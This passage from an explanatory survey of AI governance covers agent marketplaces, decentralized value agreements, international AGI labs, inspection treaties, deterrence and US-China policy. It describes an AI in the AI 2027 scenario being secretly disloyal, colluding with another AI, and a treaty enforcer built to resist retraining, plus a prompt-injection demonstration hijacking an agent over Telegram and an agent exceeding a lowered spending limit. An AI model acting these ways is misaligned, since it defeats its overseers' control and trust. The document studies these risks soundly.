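Ruan wants people to build these institutions soon, before agents' habits become fixed. But an early mistake in the top layer would be especially hard to correct, since all the norms and laws below would depend on it.

### Who can act without a single governor

Reid and colleagues start from what each party is able to do. Their three tiers differ in who can apply a control.

| Setting | Who can act | Example of a control |
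|---|---|---|
| One organisation runs every agent | That organisation | Make agents pass work on in a fixed format |
| Several organisations share a framework | Each organisation for its own agents, and the framework for dealings between them | Hold a purchase for a cooling-off period |
| Open environment | Each organisation for its own agents, and volunteers who build common standards | Deal only through trusted infrastructure |

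In one example, a company mistakenly authorises its purchasing agent to spend $20,000, then lowers the limit to $10,000 during a negotiation that lasts several days. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit. The company could have corrected an internal order by itself, but it has to take this deal through the marketplace's dispute process. A cooling-off period would have given it time to cancel.

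In an open environment, an organisation can restrict its agents to narrow tasks or join others in polycentric governance. Polycentric governance depends on shared registries that show who owns each agent and how it has behaved. Technical standards for proving an agent's identity exist, but no widely trusted body issues credentials to agents. Reid and colleagues compare this gap to the one in secure browsing before Let's Encrypt began certifying websites for free.

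Without reliable identities, one agent can register under many names and praise itself, which security researchers call a *Sybil attack*. On Moltbook, researchers could identify only about 17,000 people behind the agents, or one person for every 88 agents.

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) describes further tools that do not need a single governor. *Commitment devices*, such as contracts that software carries out automatically, let agents make binding promises. *Incident reporting* systems collect information about harmful events and respond to them, and *rollbacks* void or undo an agent's actions. Someone must still decide whether an incident was a breach and whether to void a deal. The paper also raises the question of whether private companies will provide enough commitment devices. They may not, because a company that pays for a tool everyone can use faces the second-order free-rider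 problem.

### Agreeing on values without an aggregator

All these arrangements need rules, and most leave the writing to a designer, an operator or a negotiation. Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements*, propose a procedure by which agents form several agreements instead of one:

1. Each agent rates the options under each value, gives each value a weight and sets limits on how different its partners' views may be.
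2. It connects to agents whose views are within both sides' limits.
3. It moves its ratings and weights slightly towards those of its partners, while its original views pull it back.
4. It drops partners whose views are now too different and adds any that have come close enough.
5. The agents repeat this, with a weaker pull back each time, until every connected group shares one set of ratings and weights.

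In an example from the paper, four friends are choosing how to travel. They rate the safety of a private car at 7, 3, 3 and 1 out of 7. The procedure gives more influence to friends who care more about safety, because they lose more when that rating changes. On this rating alone, the four would settle on about 3.1. If the first friend's view is too far from the others', the other three settle on 2.5 and the first keeps 7.

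Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues tested the procedure on the views of 876 people about energy policy in a Dutch municipality. The tightest limits produced 45 groups, many with only one member. Loosening the limits reduced the number of groups to eight, then three, then one. When there were eight groups, one ranked making the municipality the sustainable energy supplier for the whole country first, and another ranked it last. In a second test, on attitudes to religion, divorce and same-sex parents in 36 European countries, the number of groups fell from 11 to two and then one. Most people and countries had views closer to their group's agreement than to the single agreement from an earlier, centralised method.

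The limits protect agents less than they seem to, because the procedure compares agents' current views rather than their original ones. Suppose five agents rate something at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, care about it equally and each accept a difference of up to 1.5. Each starts one point away from another agent, and through a series of small concessions all five can end up at 3. The first agent has then moved two points, which is more than its limit.

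Agents can also gain by lying. If the first friend claimed to give safety a weight of 0.8 instead of 0.2, and the others stayed connected, the agreed rating would rise from 3.1 to 5.6. The tests used survey answers, so nobody had a reason to lie. The procedure also covers only how values are written, so each group would still need someone to detect and respond to breaches, perhaps a local steward of the kind Tang proposed.

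### Amending the rules

In *Institutional AI*, the graph stays the same while the agents are running. A digital fingerprint reveals any change to the manifest, but agents have no vote on it. The paper leaves how to revise graphs to later research. Under a shared framework, either the members amend the rules by agreement or the platform does it for them. If Cedar is the platform, the other buyers' influence depends on which method the original agreement specified.

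In an open environment, anyone can publish a better standard, but it has little effect until many others adopt it. The procedure proposed by Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues makes change easiest, because an agent whose views have changed can join another group. For the same reason, it cannot produce a rule that has to bind everyone.

### When the enforcer fails

If the Oracle misreads the market, the Controller will follow the manifest and fine innocent firms. An outsider could use the public log to help prove the mistake, but not to overrule the Controller. The shared record that Hyland-Wood and colleagues tested also lets other organisations refuse a cheating member's actions. In the layered market, monitoring or regulation might catch what the market's own rules miss.

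A framework can also limit the damage with an automatic halt, like the ones that stop trading when share prices crash. Reid and colleagues point out that no single operator can halt a failure that spreads across an open environment. Each platform would have to stop its own part, and it is unclear whether the law would protect an operator that interrupted everyone's business by mistake. Rollbacks are also limited. A registry can withdraw a corrupted tool but cannot retrieve confidential data the tool has already sent elsewhere.

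### Leaving for a laxer platform

The firms in the Cournot trial could not switch platforms. If they could, a firm that earned 1,440 per round under enforcement and 1,800 without it would move to the platform without enforcement, unless the stricter one offered something worth at least 360 per round, such as customers who trusted it.

A sealed market can stop an agent from trading outside it, but it can't stop the agent's owner from running another agent elsewhere. Agents can also leave without their owners' knowledge. Reid and colleagues describe a demonstration in which the security company Zenity Labs used hidden instructions to make an OpenClaw agent accept messages from an attacker over Telegram, a channel outside its owner's control. An owner can reduce this risk by allowing the agent to contact only services on an approved list.

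In an open environment, an agent expelled from one platform can return under another name or move to a platform with no rules. The main restraint is that other agents may refuse to deal with it, which works only if enough of them check credentials and turn down profitable business. Payment networks may restrain it more effectively, because an agent needs to pay wherever it trades. Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026, already lets merchants and banks recognise that an agent is making a purchase. If the major networks required a verified owner for every agent, an agent could not escape the requirement just by moving to a laxer marketplace, but the networks would then be central enforcers.

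## Proposals for coordinating AI developers

A payment network can shut out a misbehaving agent, but it cannot stop a company from training a more dangerous one. Restraining the companies is another social dilemma, because a developer that slows down for safety may lose its lead to one that does not. Proposed solutions range from a single international laboratory to the current practice of each company deciding what its own models should value.

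### One laboratory for the world

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, propose the most centralised arrangement, in which one international laboratory has a monopoly on advanced AI:

1. Member states ban everyone else from training runs that use more than a set amount of computation.
2. Cloud-computing companies, which already track the size of the jobs they run, block anything larger. The states check each other's enforcement.
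3. A state that breaks the ban or stays outside the treaty loses access to advanced chips, their designs and the equipment for making them.
4. The laboratory starts with systems no more capable than existing ones and moves on only after proving them safe.

The arrangement depends on where members set the cap. Hausenloy and colleagues suggested 10²⁴ operations per training run. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario of how superhuman AI might arrive, estimates that GPT-4 had already used about 20 times that much. According to GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks*, frameworks in South Korea and China now use a threshold of roughly 10²⁶ operations to single out systems for special treatment, rather than to cap training.

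A fixed cap also weakens as training methods improve. If the computation needed for a given ability halved every year, anyone could train a model like GPT-4 within the cap after a little over four years. Hausenloy and colleagues therefore propose lowering the cap over time.

The laboratory's staff would strongly influence what its systems value, under whatever supervision the treaty provided. *Taking control* (2023), which pairs MAGIC with a global cap, promises democratic oversight and leaves world leaders and AI experts to decide when a new step would be safe and beneficial. All members would share the benefits, but Hausenloy and colleagues accept that security may require excluding many members from the most advanced research. They also accept that one laboratory may find safe methods more slowly than many would. Their alternative is a network of fewer than ten laboratories, each with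 its own scientific direction, but the network would be harder to secure.

A "CERN for AI" is named after the European physics laboratory, where states share equipment that few could afford alone. Such a project would not necessarily have a monopoly. In Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, MacAskill tentatively supports an international project and drafts a treaty for his preferred version.

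### Inspectors instead of a monopoly

The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects civil nuclear plants to check that no state diverts material to weapons. It cannot punish a state itself, so it reports serious breaches to the UN Security Council. An equivalent for AI would leave development to companies and countries and centralise only the detection, and perhaps the judging, of breaches.

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the website of a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, would have an international agency enforce a ban on building superintelligence. The agency would verify that AI chips do only permitted work, such as running existing chatbots. According to the notes to Article VII, countries could keep using their chips as long as the agency could verify this, which gives them a reason to join.

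This arrangement would require closer inspection than a monopoly. Under a monopoly, an inspector only has to find large training runs outside the one permitted laboratory, because all of them are illegal. When some are legal, the inspector also has to know what each one is for, and may learn commercial or military secrets. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) likewise conclude that a monopoly would need less invasive monitoring, though it might erode national sovereignty. They think it is too soon to tell which arrangement is more feasible.

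Inspection works better than a complete shutdown when a country has hidden chips. *AI 2027* gives the example of a country that secretly keeps 5% of its computing power and can do research at about 5% of its former speed. If everyone else has stopped, that country slowly pulls ahead. But if the monitored data centres continue safe research at, say, half speed, they remain ten times faster than the hidden data centre.

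AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, recommends a plan, whereas the group's earlier *AI 2027* was a forecast. Under the plan, the United States and China would jointly regulate the most advanced AI and delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. This would centralize regulation but leave development distributed. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that several companies in several countries would continue to build AI, but slowly. The plan's aims include spreading power widely and keeping the arrangement reversible, according to Rodriguez and Cox's introduction to an interview with the project's Daniel Kokotajlo.

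Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that the plan would cover about 99% of the world's AI computing power within roughly three years, although many of the necessary systems do not exist. Each country would also have to trust the other's declarations, the inspectors and the bodies that settle disputes. Choussat and Khoja (2026), in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, think the two countries could do without new technology by giving auditors comprehensive access to the major AI companies. That answers the objection about missing systems but makes trust in the inspectors more important.

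An agreement can also fail inside a single country. *Local detours on a narrow path* examines a proposed 20-year moratorium on the most powerful models. The moratorium would rely partly on independent national agencies, but an agency that its government controls may not enforce the treaty against companies the government favours.

### Treaties that AI systems enforce

In *AI 2027*, the United States and China eventually hand enforcement of a peace treaty to an AI system, Consensus-1. Their superintelligent AIs design it to put upholding the treaty first, whatever orders or retraining it later receives. Both countries then replace their chips with new ones that can run only Consensus-1, at the same pace so that neither gains by backing out halfway. They don't have to find every old chip, because once most chips run the new system, a government that wanted to attack would first have to defeat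 its own Consensus-1 machines.

The story also shows how such an enforcer can go wrong. The Chinese AI is disloyal to its makers and has struck a secret bargain with the American one, which Consensus-1 also enforces. The White House knows about the bargain, but the Chinese leadership does not. About two years later, AI systems help to overthrow the Chinese government. Kokotajlo and colleagues do not recommend this path. A jointly built enforcer upholds whatever its designers put into it, and a party that relies on its own AI to check the design may not find out what it will enforce. A mistake would also be very hard to correct, because the system is designed to resist retraining.

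*Treaty-Following AI* describes a distributed alternative in which each state keeps its own agents. The agents obey their state but refuse orders that would breach a designated treaty. States write the treaty, and each agent judges whether its own actions comply, so the system largely prevents breaches instead of punishing them. Agents might apply the ordinary legal rules for interpreting treaties, or the treaty could set up a special court to settle what it means.

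Having states deploy AI agents that follow a treaty could require less intrusive monitoring, because a state would not have to reveal everything its agents do. But the state would have to prove that all its important agents follow the treaty, and it could show inspectors a compliant agent while running a different one elsewhere. The proposal covers only agents that states deploy and leaves those of private companies for later.

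### Mutual deterrence

States might restrain one another without a treaty. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a version of this called *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*, in which rivals sabotage the AI project of any state that seems about to gain overwhelming power through it. Every state faces this threat, so each has a reason not to seek such power.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that an *intelligence recursion*, in which AI systems design their successors with no humans doing the research, would clearly justify sabotage. Intelligence agencies would look for signs of one. A state's first response might be a minor disruption, followed by more severe sabotage if the rival continued. Data centres are hard to put underground because they are large and give off a lot of heat. A powerful state could also block the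 supply of chips for months or years.

Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack. Under this proposal, sabotage comes before the danger has fully developed, so it can work even if the victim never learns who was responsible. Critics doubt that the threat of sabotage would deter anyone. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, argue that a state loses its project whether it stops voluntarily or is sabotaged, so it may as well carry on.

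Suppose a state values success at 100 and stopping at 0, and loses 10 if it continues and saboteurs destroy the project. On average, the state gains by continuing if its chance of success is above 9%. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that it would also have to spend heavily on protecting itself. If protection costs 30, the chance has to be above 36%. But protection also raises the chance of success, so the threat of sabotage deters the state only if sabotage remains much cheaper than defence.

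Another critic, David Abecassis, thinks a recursion could take only days or weeks, too little time for rivals to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja expect months or years, and say states could set an earlier limit if necessary. They also think a limit can be somewhat vague, since American threats to respond to a devastating cyberattack have worked without an exact definition of one.

Under this arrangement, each state judges its rivals' projects for itself and may be wrong. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor information could lead states to attack too early, and that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer outright war if it could neither sabotage its rivals nor steal their models. They regard these as dangers of any race to superintelligence, and want states to reduce them through talks, inspections and an agreed series of escalating responses. These measures would make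 deterrence more like a treaty. Deterrence still would not enforce values, because a state could train its AI to be cruel and face no sabotage as long as the AI was too weak to threaten anyone.

### Private regulators that compete

Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed another distributed arrangement in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). A government decides what outcomes it wants and licenses private companies as regulators to achieve them. Every AI developer has to hire one. The regulators write detailed rules, check that their clients follow them, and compete to do this well and cheaply. The government checks the regulators and can withdraw their licences. Elected officials therefore choose the goals without having to understand each new technique.

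Developers may prefer the most lenient regulator, so the arrangement works only if the government can tell which regulators are failing. This is feasible for frequent harms such as fraud, but much harder for rare disasters. Suppose the government tolerates one disaster per 1,000 years of a developer's operation, and a lax regulator allows one per 100. If that regulator has 20 clients, there is still a 37% chance that none of them will cause a disaster in five years. The government would have to inspect the regulator's methods as well as its results, and would need some of the expertise that the arrangement was supposed to make unnecessary.

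### Separate constitutions

AI developers currently write the fullest accounts of what AI systems should value, such as Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec. Each company trains its models on its own document, tests them, and decides what to do when they depart from it. Setting and enforcing values is therefore centralized within each company but distributed across the industry.

Anthropic's constitution of January 2026 says that people who seized power illegitimately have always needed many others to cooperate, such as soldiers and officials, and that AI could make those people unnecessary. Anthropic therefore wants its model, Claude, to think of itself as one of these "many hands" and to refuse to help with such seizures of power, even if Anthropic asks. Helping anyone seize extreme and illegitimate control is among the few things Claude must never do.

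OpenAI's Model Spec, in its late 2025 versions, puts more of the duty on the company. OpenAI states that humanity should control how AI is used and how its behaviour is shaped, and promises not to allow the use of its models to undermine human autonomy or erode participation in civic life. This promise is only as reliable as the company's management. Anthropic's approach would still offer some protection if the management went bad, provided the training had worked and nobody retrained the model.

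OpenAI and Anthropic each set values only for their own models. OpenAI applies its basic prohibitions to every deployment of its models, while Anthropic's constitution covers only its general-access models, and the company says that some specialised ones don't fully fit it. Their rules overlap on the gravest dangers, such as help with weapons of mass destruction, but other developers can ignore both. Anthropic also notes that copies of one model make highly correlated choices, so their mistakes compound. Several constitutions may not help much, since models from different companies often make the same mistakes too.

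| Proposal | Who sets the rules or values | Who finds breaches | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single laboratory | Member states and the laboratory | Cloud companies and other states | Loss of access to chips |
| Inspectorate | Treaty members | International inspectors | Limits on using chips, or penalties from states |
| Jointly built AI | Those who design it | The AI | The AI resists the offender |
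| Treaty-following agents | States | Each agent checks its own orders | The agent refuses |
| Mutual deterrence | Each state sets its own limits | Intelligence agencies | Sabotage |
| Licensed private regulators | Government sets goals, regulators write rules | Regulators, with government checks | Penalties for developers, lost licences for regulators |
| Company constitutions | Each company | The company, its users and outside researchers | Retraining, or lost customers |

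Most of these arrangements could enforce safety limits without deciding what AI systems should value. The single laboratory would have to decide, because it would build the world's only advanced systems.

### One project or several

The philosophical case for a singleton applies on a smaller scale to companies racing one another. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) considers whether to merge the Western developers into one project close to the American government. A merger would end most of the racing among them, but regulation could reduce it too. Competition also benefits safety, since companies examine each other's systems and may publish safety research to look more responsible than their rivals.

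Pooling computing power by merging American AI projects might give the United States a longer lead over China, and therefore more time to pause at a dangerous moment. But China might respond by merging its own projects, and a U.S. government that had justified its merger by the need to beat China would find it harder to defend a pause.

Having several projects can also raise the risk that a model is stolen. If each of three projects has a 10% chance per year of losing a model to thieves, the chance that at least one of them does is 27%. A single project with the same security would have a 10% chance, but it would be a more valuable target, and its advantage would disappear if foreign agencies tried hard enough to raise its risk to 27%. Forethought also suggests that the government could supply or require strong security at several companies.

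More projects mean more chances for one of them to build an uncontrollable system. If each of five projects has an independent 5% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one does is 23%. This weak-link problem is the strongest reason to want a central authority if one such system would be enough to cause a catastrophe. If other projects' systems could contain it, having several projects would be an advantage, because a single project would have no one else to contain its mistakes. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* adds that one organisation would put less effort into testing its systems than a whole industry does, so it would be more likely to miss a deceptive AI.

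The greatest danger of a single project is that someone could use it to seize power. In *AI 2027*, a committee of ten to twenty executives and officials controls the leading AI. Its members can read one another's conversations with the system, so none of them can secretly use it to plot against the others. This doesn't protect the public if the members act together. If the AI's instructions give the chief executive the highest authority, that person could also order it to make its successors secretly loyal. Forethought thinks secret loyalties would be harder to discover with only one project, because fewer outsiders would know enough to find them.

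Supporters of a single project can reply that its founders could provide for courts, audits and broad access to its products. Forethought considers these weaker than competition, since a powerful enough project could abandon them. A company with rivals has to keep selling good products to survive. A seizure of power might also be permanent once institutions run on AI.

Forethought finds it very unclear whether centralising AI development would be good, but concludes that it would probably be harmful because it would concentrate power. Its analysis concerns a Western project under strong American influence. An international project such as MAGIC would face less foreign hostility and might have more outside supervision, so the conclusion does not directly apply to it. In *AI 2040 is it actually a deal*, a discussion of the AI Futures Project's Plan A, one participant similarly argues for keeping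 several developers under joint regulation. The participant reasons that governments and companies would find it harder to abuse their control of AI if more companies and countries were at the frontier and the public knew more about how they train it.

### American and Chinese policy in December 2026

According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026), Congress had three major proposals before it by early December, none of which had become law. Each would create a regulator within the Commerce Department that could test advanced models and block dangerous ones.

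- **FRONTIER Act:** It sets no binding federal safety standards.
- **MONITOR Act:** Developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model.
- **SAFE AI Act:** Government evaluators would work inside AI companies, and developers would be liable for unintended actions by their models that harm others. The government could also require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

All three would centralise enforcement within the United States, though they would leave stronger state laws in place.

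The government had meanwhile begun to control releases without a new law. A June 2026 executive order invited companies to give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) treats the result as licensing in practice. In November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to disclose information about the framework. Developers and the public therefore cannot easily tell what counts as a breach, a weakness in any enforcer that wants others to adjust their conduct in advance.

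These measures concern safety and security, but both governments have also made rules about values. Since 2023, China has required public generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values". In July 2025, the White House directed American agencies to buy only language models that were truthful and ideologically neutral. The two standards would be hard to combine in one code, whereas GCSP finds that the two countries share some concerns about losing control of AI.

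Their talks have stayed close to that overlap. Center for International Security and Strategy's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026) reports that the two presidents agreed in Beijing in May to begin a dialogue between governments. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* notes that only China at first announced this as a formal result, and that neither country had a fully mature system for governing AI. After another summit in September, the United States announced the dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents.

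Experts disagreed about what the dialogue should attempt. The Center for American Progress wanted the two sides to discuss slowing the development of the most advanced models. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* favours "parallel" action, in which each country adopts safety measures for its own reasons and shares what it learns. Parallel action needs no inspectors or penalties, so it could start immediately, but it would not restrain a country that expected to gain by racing.

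The presidents met again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, as Catherine Thorbecke (December 2026) reports in *The AI arms race has a new front*. In its account, China called for keeping AI under human control. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America (November 2026), in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, found no mention of this in the written statements. Such a rule is closer to a shared value than a limit on computing power is. Neither country had announced how anyone would detect a breach or what would follow one.
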